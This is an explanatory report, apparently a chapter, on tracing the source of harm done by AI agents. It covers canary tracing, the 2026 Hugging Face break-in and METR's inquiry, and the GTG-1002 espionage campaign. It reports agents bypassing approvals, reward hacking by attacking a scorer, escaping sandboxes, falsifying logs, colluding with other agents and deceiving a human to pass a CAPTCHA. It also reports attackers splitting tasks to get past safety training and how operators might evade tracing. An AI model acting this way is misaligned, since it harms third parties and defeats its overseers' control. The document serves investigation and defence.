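Harmful intermediate steps towards an assigned goal are usually faulty delegation too. A participant in IMDA's discussions described a real agent that had fixed a software bug and needed approval for the release from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way round the approval and released the fix. Like Alice's agent, it did something forbidden to finish its assigned work. The label would change if the agent kept collecting ways round approvals after the fix was out, because it would no longer be doing this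 to finish its assigned work.

Sometimes a report of what an agent did is not enough to sort the case. IMDA mentions an agent that started diverting computer processors to mine cryptocurrency. The diversion could have come from any of the three sources. Someone might have told the agent to do it, the agent might have been trying to pay for computing that its task required, or it might have been gathering money for no assigned purpose.

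A case can also involve both an agent's own goal and a human failing. Suppose an operator receives repeated warnings that its agent resists being shut down, and gives the agent control of more servers anyway. The damage that follows should carry two labels, self-originated goal and faulty delegation. Retraining the agent would address the goal, and taking the servers away would limit what it could do in the meantime.

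### Separating a misreading from a slip

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how computer-use agents, which operate ordinary programs by clicking and typing, cause damage that nobody asked for. It counts an act as "unintended behaviour" only if the act departs from what the user meant, arises from innocent instructions and surroundings, is unsafe, and is more than a plain mistake. It excludes prompt injection because that involves an attacker.

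An agent makes a plain mistake if it understands what the user wants but slips, for instance by clicking "Delete" when it meant to click "Save". In unintended behaviour, the agent takes deliberate steps towards a harmful result. In one example, a user asked for an account with limited access to a computer. The agent apparently thought the task required password login for every account, so it switched this on and made the whole machine easier to attack. The researchers separate the two because they expect agents to slip less often as they grow more capable, but think they may continue to misread what people want.

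Both kinds of failure are faulty delegation. Jones and colleagues have another category for agents that pursue misaligned objectives, such as preserving themselves or deceiving people. Other experiments have tested for such behaviour, but Jones and colleagues did not try to produce it, so their results are evidence about misread instructions and not about agents' own goals.

The researchers started with ordinary computing tasks and had an AI model reword the instructions slightly, keeping them innocent and realistic. One task was to email students who had not paid their tuition. The new wording also asked the agent to include "any supporting finance documents for context", and the agent attached a file showing every student's payment status. If an instruction caused no harm, the AI model revised it and tried again, up to ten times. They began with 361 "seeds" from 66 tasks, each pairing a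 possible harm with a first rewording.

The table gives the share of seeds that led to harm, as judged by an AI evaluator.

| Agent | Tasks in the operating system | Tasks across several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% of 109 seeds | 60.8% of 194 seeds |
| Operator | 81.6% of 136 seeds | 67.8% of 171 seeds |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 85.0% of 60 seeds | 86.7% of 60 seeds |

For Haiku and Operator, the researchers kept only tasks that had caused no harm in five runs with the original wording, so the rewording probably caused the harm. They did not apply this filter to Claude 4.6 Opus, a newer and more capable model, so its figures are hard to compare with the others. When they started from the 30 seeds that had produced the worst harm in Haiku, Opus still caused harm in 80% of the operating system seeds and 70% of the rest.

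These percentages measure how often a persistent search can find an innocent wording that goes wrong, not how often ordinary users will have trouble. Between 68.8% and 86.2% of the successes needed at least one revision after the first rewording. The successful wordings were quite ordinary, though, and many were vague requests to tidy up that led agents to delete too much.

The evaluator also made errors. Three researchers checked a sample of its judgements by majority vote, and confirmed 79.5% of the runs it marked as harmful and 98% of those it marked as harmless. As a rough correction, applying the 79.5% rate to Haiku's 72.5% would reduce it to about 58%. In one group of severe operating system cases, the evaluator counted harm from Claude 4.5 Opus in 93.3% of seeds, but the human checkers confirmed it in only 56.7%.

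The distinction between misreadings and slips is less reliable than the count of harms, because it depends largely on the agent's stated reasoning. If an agent writes that it must change the login settings for everyone and then does so, the researchers can tell that the click was deliberate. But they call such reasoning an "imperfect proxy", since it may not match the process that produced the action, and an agent might conceal a plan. Operator does not show its reasoning, so the evaluator had to infer from its actions alone whether a harmful step was deliberate. Operator's figures may therefore include more slips than the other agents' figures.

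The same weakness affects the class booking. The main evidence that Alice's agent knowingly broke her rule is the reasoning it wrote before the hack. IMDA cautions that a model generates such explanations the same way it generates any other text, and that they may not reflect how it reached its decision. The agent might have failed to apply her rule, and the sentence about her being asleep might have had no effect on what it did. Rerunning the agent under changed circumstances relies less on its own account, but an investigator of a real incident would first need a record of what the agent did that night.

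## Finding the source of a harm that has happened

An investigator has to find out whose agent did the damage and why it acted as it did. The victim's records alone rarely answer either question. A sensible order of work is:

1. Trace the act to a deployment and an account.
2. Preserve the instructions, permissions, logs and model version.
3. Compare what the agent did with what people told it to do.
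4. Rerun the task with the suspected cause changed.
5. State a conclusion and how uncertain it is.

Suppose a hospital's booking site crashes overnight under millions of automated requests. The hospital should save its own records at once, but it can't ask for anyone else's until it knows whose agent sent the requests. The agent's operator may not know that anything is wrong. Once found, the operator should keep everything an investigator would need to reproduce the incident, including the exact wording of the task, any standing instructions, the tools and accounts the agent could use, the pages it read and the safeguards that were switched on. The operator should also record the exact model version, because an updated model may behave differently.

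Comparing the agent's actions with its instructions may quickly show the source of the harm. If the operator wrote "take this site down", the harm came from malicious use. If the operator wrote "check for free appointments every ten minutes" and the agent checked a hundred times a second, the agent carried out an innocent task badly. If the instructions don't explain the agent's requests to the site at all, the investigator needs to rerun the agent.

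A rerun should change one suspected cause and keep everything else the same. To test for a bad instruction, investigators correct the wording. To test for prompt injection, they remove the page that may have contained the hidden text. To test for a goal of the agent's own, they remove the reason the task gave it to act, as in the rerun of Alice's class booking. They need many runs of each version because agents' behavior varies between runs, and an isolated copy of the environment so that the test does no damage.

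### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's records | What the agent did, when, and from which internet addresses | Who deployed it, or what task it had |
| Model provider's logs | Which account used the model, and what text went in and came out | What the agent's other software did outside the provider's systems |
| Instructions and permissions | What people asked for and allowed | How the agent understood them, or what people left unwritten |
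| Agent's written reasoning | What the agent had noticed and which options it considered | Which of its stated reasons, if any, led to the act |
| Reruns | Whether the behaviour depends on a particular cause | What happened originally, if the model or its surroundings have since changed |

Harmless-looking instructions do not prove that the operator meant no harm. A fraudster can split a plan into tasks such as collecting addresses, drafting a letter and copying a bank's logo, and give each one to the agent separately. An instruction to commit fraud is much stronger evidence of the operator's intent, if the investigator can show who wrote it.

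Written reasoning is better evidence of what an agent knew than of why it acted. If an agent writes that a server is off limits and then enters it, the investigator can be fairly confident that the agent knew about the restriction. The agent's stated reason for going ahead is less reliable because, as in Alice's case, that reason may have played no part in the decision.

### Joining the victim's records to the provider's

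Neither the hospital nor the model's provider can identify the operator on its own. The hospital can see the requests but not the account behind them. The provider, which hosts the model and answers the agent's calls to it, can see the account and the text of each call. But it can't see what the agent does elsewhere, and it may be serving a huge number of other sessions at the same moment.

Chocron and colleagues propose joining these halves with "canaries", signals that an investigator plants where the agent will read them. The investigator would be someone with the authority to request log searches from providers, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, acting on the victim's report. The investigator draws a few signals at random from a long list and keeps the choice secret, then puts them into a web page, message or file that the agent is about to read and notes when the agent reads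 it. Each provider receives the signals and a narrow time window, searches its logs for sessions in that window whose text contains enough of the signals, and produces a ranked list of matching sessions and their accounts. The investigator never sees unrelated customers' conversations.

If the operator is careless but honest, the signal can be as simple as a made-up reference number in a support message, because the provider only has to search for that exact string. In the experiments, the researchers recovered every code they planted in conversations and hacking exercises, as long as it reached the model. Codes on web pages were sometimes lost when other software summarised the page first.

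A malicious operator can defeat this by rewording everything before it reaches the model. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use signals that depend on meaning, such as the topic of a phone call combined with the caller's mood. Each signal is common, but the combination is unusual within a few minutes of logs. The table shows the share of marked sessions that the provider found when the researchers planted five such signals.

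| Setting | Signals needed for a match | No evasion | Operator rewords everything | Operator knows the full list of possible signals | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |

In the last kind of attack, the operator knows every signal the investigator might have used, but not which five the investigator did use, and rewrites any that appear. This works very well in conversations, where a signal may occur in only one message, but hardly works on web pages, which repeat their purpose in headings, menus and text.

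Evasion also makes an agent less useful to its operator. When the researchers planted nine signals in each conversation, the same attack reduced detection only to 84.7%, and the rewriting lost 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers in the messages. A scammer whose agent keeps losing names and sums of money will probably steal less. In one set of hacking exercises, rewriting cut the agent's success rate from 39% to 17%. An operator could instead make the agent ignore any message that contains too many possible signals, but in one test this discarded 84% of ordinary conversations.

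Because of these false matches, a provider should treat the result as a list of leads. If 10,000 other sessions were active in the window, a false match rate of 1.5% would add about 150 innocent sessions to the list, and 10.6% would add about 1,060. Requiring all five signals on web pages reduced false matches to 2%, but detection fell to 86.3%. When nine signals were planted in conversations and six were required for a match, only 0.2% of unmarked conversations matched, but the provider missed about a fifth of the marked ones.

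Real detection rates may be lower than these. The conversations were synthetic, and the marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the signals easier to detect. The false-match rate for hacking comes from only 150 sessions.

The method does not cover operators who run a model entirely on their own machines, because no provider has logs to search. It does cover downloadable models run by a hosting company. A gang that wants to avoid tracing could buy its own hardware, although Chocron and colleagues argue that most operators, including criminals, prefer hosted models because they are more capable and easier to use. The agent also has to read the planted text, so the method suits harm that is still going on. The method identifies an account, and the investigator must still find out what the account's owner wanted.

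### How Hugging Face and OpenAI found the same agents

In the July 2026 break-in, one of the four earlier test cases, OpenAI was the developer, operator and user of the agents. Even so, the two companies took a week after the attack ended to connect it with OpenAI.

The main intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it, shut the agents out and announced it on 16 July. The attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI as the company responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity connected with one of its tests, but its staff did not yet link this activity to the intrusion.

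On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after finding that an attacker had taken them. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. Stolen credentials can pass from one attacker to another, so these other two matches made the link between the agents and the attack much more convincing. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part on 21 July.

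Hugging Face might have found the source sooner by placing a canary, a unique code, in a file the agents were reading and asking the large providers to search for it. But the agents were part of an internal OpenAI test, so the search would have worked only if OpenAI had included its own research sessions as well as its customers' accounts.

OpenAI had part of its half of the evidence before the attack. On 27 June an alert led its staff to agents misbehaving in an earlier run of the same test, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. The company now accepts that it could have responded faster to some early signals. Staff had traced the activity to its source, but those in charge of the response did not understand how serious it was.

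The investigation also shows that preserving evidence can conflict with making systems safe. In early July, OpenAI replaced a compromised internal server with a clean one, which erased the messages agents had left there for one another. After the break-in, it blocked both outside investigators and its own researchers from running the model behind most of the attack. This was a reasonable precaution, since the model had just broken into another company, but it prevented the most useful rerun, which would have used that model.

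### What the agents were trying to do

The most detailed evidence on motive is in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

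The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to break into an assigned program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of secret text as proof. The instructions made clear that an agent should use only that weakness and would fail if it used another method. METR found no agent that had concluded attacking Hugging Face was part of the task, and many agents wrote that it was not. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

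This corrects the impression given by Fortune (2026), which reported in late July that the models might not even have considered their work cheating. Fortune quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He may well have been right about that. From the victim's side, the agent seemed to explore cautiously, but the transcripts on OpenAI's side show that agents also often knew they had no permission to be there.

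METR used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned wanting access to the scorer (the software that would mark their work) or information about it, 89 mentioned looking for solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%.

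OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on agents looking up answers online. It identifies four patterns behind the attack: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. The two accounts differ on what the agents hoped to find at Hugging Face, but in both the agents' main purpose was to pass the test.

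Most of the agents already had the secret text, or a way to work it out, before the attack began. They attacked because they had read a published description of the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the text, and they hoped to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. An investigator who did not know about this false belief might conclude that the agents had finished the task and were pursuing a separate goal.

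### How far to trust the agents' reasoning

On average, the 100 agents each gave between three and four kinds of reason. If an agent says that it wants to understand the scorer, find a solution and help its peers, any one of these reasons might have been enough on its own to make it act, but the text does not show which.

Agents' stated ethical concerns were also a poor guide to their behaviour. OpenAI describes an agent that paused after writing that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. It carried on after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. METR found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did, though a few agents refused to take part.

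The records themselves are not fully reliable either, because agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the falsifications METR found were small experiments, but it could not rule out more skilful ones. The agents appeared to be trying to deceive the scorer and showed little interest in altering their written reasoning, which makes that reasoning somewhat more credible than if they had been writing it for an audience.

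Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the investigators could not read everything. They gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was also behind about 5% of the agents involved. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also did not check in detail how the 100 agents' motives had been classified. The figure of 97 is therefore good evidence that interest in the scorer was widespread, but the exact number deserves little weight.

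The choice of transcripts affects the conclusions too. On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample can show how intruders reasoned, but it provides little evidence of how many agents refused. For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had come across the shared messages. Among 533 agents that had been active there for some hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never found the messages. The 90% figure covers only agents that had already joined an unauthorised group, so it may not apply to the rest.

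OpenAI's later tests come closest to a rerun. OpenAI measured how often a model attacks infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT. This is strong evidence that the setup matters, but it doesn't show which part made the difference, because the software and the instructions changed together. It also doesn't show whether the agents would attack anyone when they had no test to pass.

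### Scoring the break-in on all three sources

Malicious use is very unlikely. The investigators found that all or nearly all of the agents had started with an ordinary ExploitGym task, and nobody is known to have asked for an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had an interest in this conclusion, supplied the data and could remove confidential details from METR's report. But METR had access to more than a thousand transcripts that OpenAI said were unredacted, and it would have had to miss a secret human instruction in all of them.

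The evidence for faulty delegation is strong. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken into in the required way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their shared messages. OpenAI had given a very persistent model an often impossible test, without the usual safeguards and without training it well enough to stop. The agents broke the rules to pass, which is reward hacking and therefore faulty delegation.

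The main evidence that the agents had a goal of their own is how they treated one another. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that could help only other agents. Others stopped reasoning about their own task and gathered access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Nobody had asked them to do either. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents worked together legitimately, so the company may have unintentionally caused the agents to want to help one another.

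However, most of the help went toward fooling the same scorer, and many of the agents that gave up their chances believed they had little left to lose. Agents also received assignments from other agents and may have taken these for proper instructions. The effects of that coordination are a separate problem from any one agent's aim.

Faulty delegation is therefore the best main label, though a self-originated goal may also fit as a second label for the agents that put the group ahead of their own task. Investigators could check the second label by giving the same model work with no score attached and letting it find another agent's request for improper help. If it helped, its willingness to do so would not depend on having a test to pass.

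That would require access to the locked model. METR's agreement with OpenAI also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would do worse things in other circumstances. These questions matter most when the suspected source is an agent's own goals. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. By then, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. Who should pay for the damage is a legal question that such investigations would not settle.

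### Two cases that need separate evidence

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The Hugging Face break-in also began in a test, but a misconfiguration raises the question of what the agents believed. Suppose a company tells an agent to attack a practice network and connects it to a real one by mistake. If the agent takes the real network for the practice one, it is doing what it appears to have been told to do, and the harm is a clear case of faulty delegation. If it realises that the network belongs to a stranger and carries on, the case is much closer to the Hugging Face break-in. Investigators would need to search the transcripts for signs that the agent realised this, then rerun the test with a clear statement of which machines are real.

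The attack in May 2026 on RubyGems, the public library of software packages for the Ruby programming language, should not be attributed to OpenAI's agents without evidence that links them to it. Some of those agents were already reaching the internet without permission in late May, and OpenAI reports that agents used a Ruby package in an attack on 13 July. But the July attack was on one of OpenAI's own internal servers, and a shared programming language and a similar date do not link two attacks. An investigator would need something like the matching credentials, server name and storage account that connected Hugging Face's attacker to OpenAI.

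### Putting a number on the conclusion

Investigators can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each source as they find evidence. They multiply each source's starting probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that source had caused the harm. Then they divide each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

In this example, which is invented along with its numbers, an agent has broken into a company's server. Before reading the operator's records, investigators put the chance of malice at 50%, faulty delegation at 40% and a goal of the agent's own at 10%. They then find that no instruction mentions the company. They would expect a mention if the operator had ordered the attack, so they put the chance of finding none at only 10% under malice. They put it at 70% under faulty delegation, rather than higher, because a badly written task sometimes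 names the wrong target. They put it at 90% if the agent chose the target for its own purposes.

| Source | Starting probability | Chance that no instruction mentions the target | Product | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 12% |
| Faulty delegation | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 67% |
| Self-originated goal | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 21% |

The evidence fits a self-originated goal best and doubles the probability of that source. Faulty delegation is still about three times as likely as a self-originated goal, because it was four times as likely before the evidence was considered.

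The result depends on how complete the records are. Suppose the records weren't preserved for a week, and the operator could delete messages in that time. A malicious operator would probably have removed any mention of the target, so if the operator was malicious, the chance of finding no such mention might be 50% instead of 10%. The fairly clear result would then become a close one, with revised probabilities of about 40% for malice, 45% for faulty delegation and 15% for the agent's own goal.

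Investigators can further distinguish between the sources by rerunning the agent. Suppose the records are complete, and the agent leaves the server alone when rerun with its assigned work already done. Investigators judge the chance of this result to be 50% under malicious use, 90% under faulty delegation and 20% under a goal of the agent's own. Updating the probabilities in the table with these estimates raises the probability of faulty delegation to about 85% and lowers that of the agent's own goal to about 6%.

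This calculation assumes that the harm has one main source, although some harms have two. It also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. Ten sentences from one agent's reasoning should not count as ten pieces of evidence, since they may all be wrong for the same reason. The starting probabilities are often little more than guesses, so investigators should publish them and show how much the answer depends on them.

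People can act on more than the most likely source of a harm. Given the figures in the table, the operator should correct the instructions and permissions first, because faulty delegation is the most likely explanation. But a 21% chance that the agent has a goal of its own is high enough that the operator should also keep the agent away from other important systems until the rerun is finished.

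## Stopping people who use agents to do harm, and why these tools need a culprit

When an investigation shows that somebody meant to do harm, there is a person to punish, and the threat of punishment may discourage others. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses a distinction from military strategy between deterrence by punishment, which threatens a penalty after the act, and deterrence by denial, which makes the act hard to carry out. Most tools against malicious use rely on one or the other. Punishment needs a culprit, but many forms of denial also work on an agent that nobody is directing.

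### When a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that many criminals weigh what they might gain against what they might lose. On the simplest version of this view, a person holds back when

p × F > G − C

where p is the chance of punishment, F is the penalty, G is the gain from the crime and C is the cost of committing it.

Suppose a fraudster expects to gain $50,000 from a fraud that costs $2,000 to carry out, and the penalty is equivalent to losing $1,000,000. The net gain is $48,000, so the expected penalty outweighs it once the chance of punishment exceeds 4.8%. If the chance is 1%, the expected penalty is $10,000 and the fraudster goes ahead, but at 6% it is $60,000 and the fraudster holds back.

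Agents can raise this threshold by making crime cheaper. If the fraudster had to pay helpers $20,000 instead of using an agent, the net gain would be $30,000, and a 3% chance of punishment would cancel it out. Agents also make it easier to repeat a crime. A fraudster who committed the same fraud 100 times before anyone noticed would gain $4.8 million, so a maximum penalty of $1 million would not deter them even if punishment were certain, unless the court also took back the money.

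The condition assumes that people know the odds and weigh them calmly, which many criminals don't. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, reviewing the research in 2013, found much more consistent evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime than that its severity does. A government that wants fewer frauds should therefore probably hire investigators before it lengthens sentences.

Criminal penalties require spending on police, courts and prisons, and a badly drafted offence can discourage legitimate work. A broad ban on hacking with agents, for example, might deter researchers who use them to find security flaws before criminals do. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that governments criminalise election interference with AI, but note that such laws must respect free speech.

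Penalties fail mostly because the chance of punishment is low. The offender may live in a country that won't hand over suspects, or may work for its government. Bernardi and colleagues point out that terrorist groups may fear retaliation less than states do. They propose international agreements on detecting and prosecuting cyberterrorists. These agreements would make punishment more likely but take years to negotiate.

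### Identity checks and account bans

Banks have to find out who their customers are before opening an account, a practice called "know your customer". A company that sells access to an AI model can do the same by asking for an identity document, a company registration or a verified payment method. It might ask for much more from someone who wants an agent to test networks for weaknesses than from someone who wants help with homework.

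Identity checks work partly by raising the chance of punishment. In the example, raising the fraudster's chance of being punished from 1% to 6% would be enough to deter the fraud. The checks also make the fraudster spend time and money on a convincing false identity.

The checks also burden honest customers, who have to hand over private documents that thieves may steal from the provider. Some people have no suitable documents. The checks fail when criminals use stolen identities, set up shell companies or buy access from a reseller that doesn't vet its customers. They also don't cover someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

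A provider can ban an account after seeing signs of abuse, which stops the work in progress, at least for a while, and makes the crime more expensive. If the fraudster had to replace 20 banned accounts at $500 each, the fraud would cost $10,000 more, and the chance of punishment needed to deter it would fall from 4.8% to 3.8%. But a provider that bans an account at the first suspicion may lose the chance to watch what the customer does next and find out who they are.

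Bans can also affect many innocent people, because malicious customers are rare. A provider might have a million customers, 100 of them malicious. If its detector catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest, it flags about 1,090 accounts, of which about 1,000 are innocent. The provider needs people to review the flagged accounts and a way for customers to appeal, and meanwhile some of the 90 malicious customers carry on.

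### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The espionage campaign, one of the four earlier test cases, shows what these tools can do against a determined group. Anthropic described the campaign in November 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* and called the group GTG-1002. The group's targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and it got into a small number of them.

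According to Anthropic, the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted through stolen data. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack, for example to approve the move from looking around a network to breaking in. To get round the model's safety training, they split the work into harmless-looking tasks and claimed to work for a security firm running defensive tests.

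Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days working out how far it went. As the model's provider, it could see the accounts and the instructions. It banned accounts as it identified them, told affected organisations and worked with the authorities, though its report mentions no arrests. It also improved its tools for detecting such attacks.

Anthropic said with high confidence that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state, and China denied involvement. The company did not publish the evidence linking the accounts to the Chinese state, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Critics also complained that it released no indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses that other organisations could search for in their own records.

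Others doubted how much the AI had done alone. Dan Tentler, a security specialist interviewed by Ars Technica, found it hard to believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused people in the industry of using dubious studies to frighten governments into regulating open models out of existence. Anthropic had first claimed a speed of thousands of requests per second, but corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. It also reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

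The 80% to 90% figure deserves caution because it comes from one company's analysis of its own records. It may also understate the people's role, since a decision to steal a database matters more than a thousand routine scans. Even if the AI did nearly everything else, the harm was still malicious use, because people picked the victims and wanted the data.

Punishment would be unlikely to deter this group. If Anthropic is right about who they were, their own government would protect them, so their chance of being punished would be close to zero. They lost accounts and time when they were banned, but they could presumably open new accounts or switch models. An identity check might have helped more, because someone who really worked for a security firm could have proved that they did.

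### Limiting access to dangerous capabilities

A developer can also keep a dangerous capability from most customers. Bernardi and colleagues describe developers that release a model in stages or offer it only through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model on the developer's computers without getting a copy. The developer can then filter requests and withdraw access. In their framework, these measures and account bans come at the diffusion stage, before adaptation begins.

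The main drawback is lost benefits. A model with little information about viruses is less useful to a terrorist, but also to a medical student or a scientist developing a vaccine. A developer can reduce this loss by giving approved laboratories fuller access. The developer then has to decide whom to approve, and a small university may find it harder to qualify than a large drug company.

Access limits fail partly because some developers release models without any safeguards. Restricted models also leak, as Meta's Llama did a week after the company made it available to researchers on request. As Riedl and Desai note, a malicious user can also get a base model that never had safety training, although running one often takes suitable hardware and some technical skill.

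A restriction may also stop working once someone else builds an equally capable model. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that cost an estimated $4.6 million or more to train in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. The delay is still useful if defenders use it to repair the weaknesses that the capability would expose.

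Society can also restrict other things that a crime requires. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that companies make their employees' names and contact details harder to find, so that scammers have less material for spear phishing. This works even if the scammer runs a downloaded model that no provider can switch off, but customers and journalists will also find it harder to reach the right person.

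### Identifiers that tie an agent to its owner

An agent identifier is a credential that an agent presents to the websites and services it deals with. An issuer could check who the operator is and sign the credential cryptographically, so that a website can confirm it is genuine. The credential could carry a number instead of the operator's name, and the issuer would match the number to the name only after a complaint or a court order.

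Riedl and Desai find a reason for such disclosure in the law of agency. When a human agent does business for somebody else, the other party needs to know whom the agent represents, both to decide whether to deal with that person and to know who is responsible if there is a dispute. They point out that computer scientists have mostly considered the relationship between an agent and its user, and paid little attention to the third parties the agent deals with.

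Identifiers cost money to issue and check, and can make it easier to track what people do through their agents. If large websites accept only a few companies' credentials, small developers may be shut out. The credentials also have to work when an agent passes part of its task to another agent, or investigators will be able to trace an action only to an agent and not to the person behind it.

A criminal can steal a credential or send an agent without one. Identifiers therefore protect a website only if it refuses or restricts visitors that have none, which may turn away people with good reasons to stay anonymous. The canaries that Chocron and colleagues tested can help because they work without the operator's cooperation.

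### What still works when nobody chose the act

The deterrence condition describes a person making a choice. When nobody chose the harm, some of its terms no longer have a clear meaning.

| Term | A person intended the harm | The agent bungled an innocent task | The agent pursued its own aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | What the person expects to get | None, because nobody wanted the harm | Progress towards the aim, which nobody can easily measure |
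| Cost | Money, time and effort | Nobody weighs it, but an obstacle can still stop the act | An obstacle can stop the act or make another route more attractive |
| Chance of punishment | The chance that a court convicts the person | No culprit to convict | No human culprit to convict |
| Penalty | A fine or prison | Means nothing to the agent | The agent can't pay a fine or go to prison |

Riedl and Desai point out that human agents can face financial and even criminal penalties, but software agents can't. Raising the penalty for fraud from $1 million to $10 million would not stop an agent from misreading a list of unpaid invoices. It may make the company that runs the agent more careful if the company fears being held liable, but that would change the company's decisions rather than the agent's. Whether incentives could influence an agent with its own aims is a separate question.

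Some tools against misuse work even when there is no culprit. Punishment doesn't, but locking an account keeps out a confused agent as well as a fraudster's. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company shut the agents out and replaced stolen credentials before it knew whose agents they were, or that nobody had told them to attack.

Denial works slightly differently when no person has chosen to do harm. A fraudster who knows that a bank blocks large transfers may never try one, but an agent that has misread its instructions may try anyway. Designers therefore can't rely on the block to discourage the agent and need it to stop the transfer. If an agent is pursuing an aim of its own, designers also have to expect it to look for a way around the block.

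Account bans also work when there is no culprit. A provider can cut off an agent that is flooding a hospital's website whether its operator is a vandal or a clinic that mistakenly set it to send requests too often. A phone call to the clinic may work even better, and an identity check gives the provider somebody to call. A ban is less effective if the agent has found other accounts to use.

Bernardi and colleagues suggest that social media platforms require proof of humanity, evidence that a person is behind a new account, to make it harder for bots to spread disinformation. This check doesn't depend on why a bot wants an account, so it could also keep out an agent that nobody sent. But it would also exclude useful agents, such as one that helps a blind person use the site. Agents can also get people to pass the check for them. In a test OpenAI described in 2023, its GPT-4 model, with some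 help from researchers, pretended to have poor eyesight to get a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots.

An identifier can reveal an agent that nobody is directing, and an honest operator will usually want to hear about it. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had carried credentials naming OpenAI, Hugging Face could have contacted the company on the first day. But those agents had already escaped their sandbox and used stolen credentials, so they might have discarded their own. Identifiers are probably most useful for agents that make mistakes, because such agents have no reason to hide who runs them.

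### The Stop Rogue AI Act

In September 2026, US Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed national standards for finding and identifying agents in the Stop Rogue AI Act. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, many organisations have no reliable way to know which agents are running on their networks, because employees can start them and suppliers can build them into other software.

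The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, to explain how organisations can:

- keep a continuous inventory of the agents on their systems;
- verify who built and who operates each agent, without relying on the supplier's word;
- monitor agents for prompt injection, data theft and actions outside their approved limits;
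- deny or revoke an agent's access at any time.

Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* adds that the standards should cover tamper-proof logs, which would help investigators because agents in the Hugging Face case falsified some of their records. NIST would have a year after the bill became law to write the standards. They would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push federal contractors to meet them. Federal agencies would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents.

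In IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, Gottheimer says the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country". This overstates what the bill would do, because its standard is mostly voluntary. Number plates work because the law requires every car to have one and the police can stop a car without one. Under this bill, a criminal could still send an agent with no identifier, and a private company could still choose to let it in.

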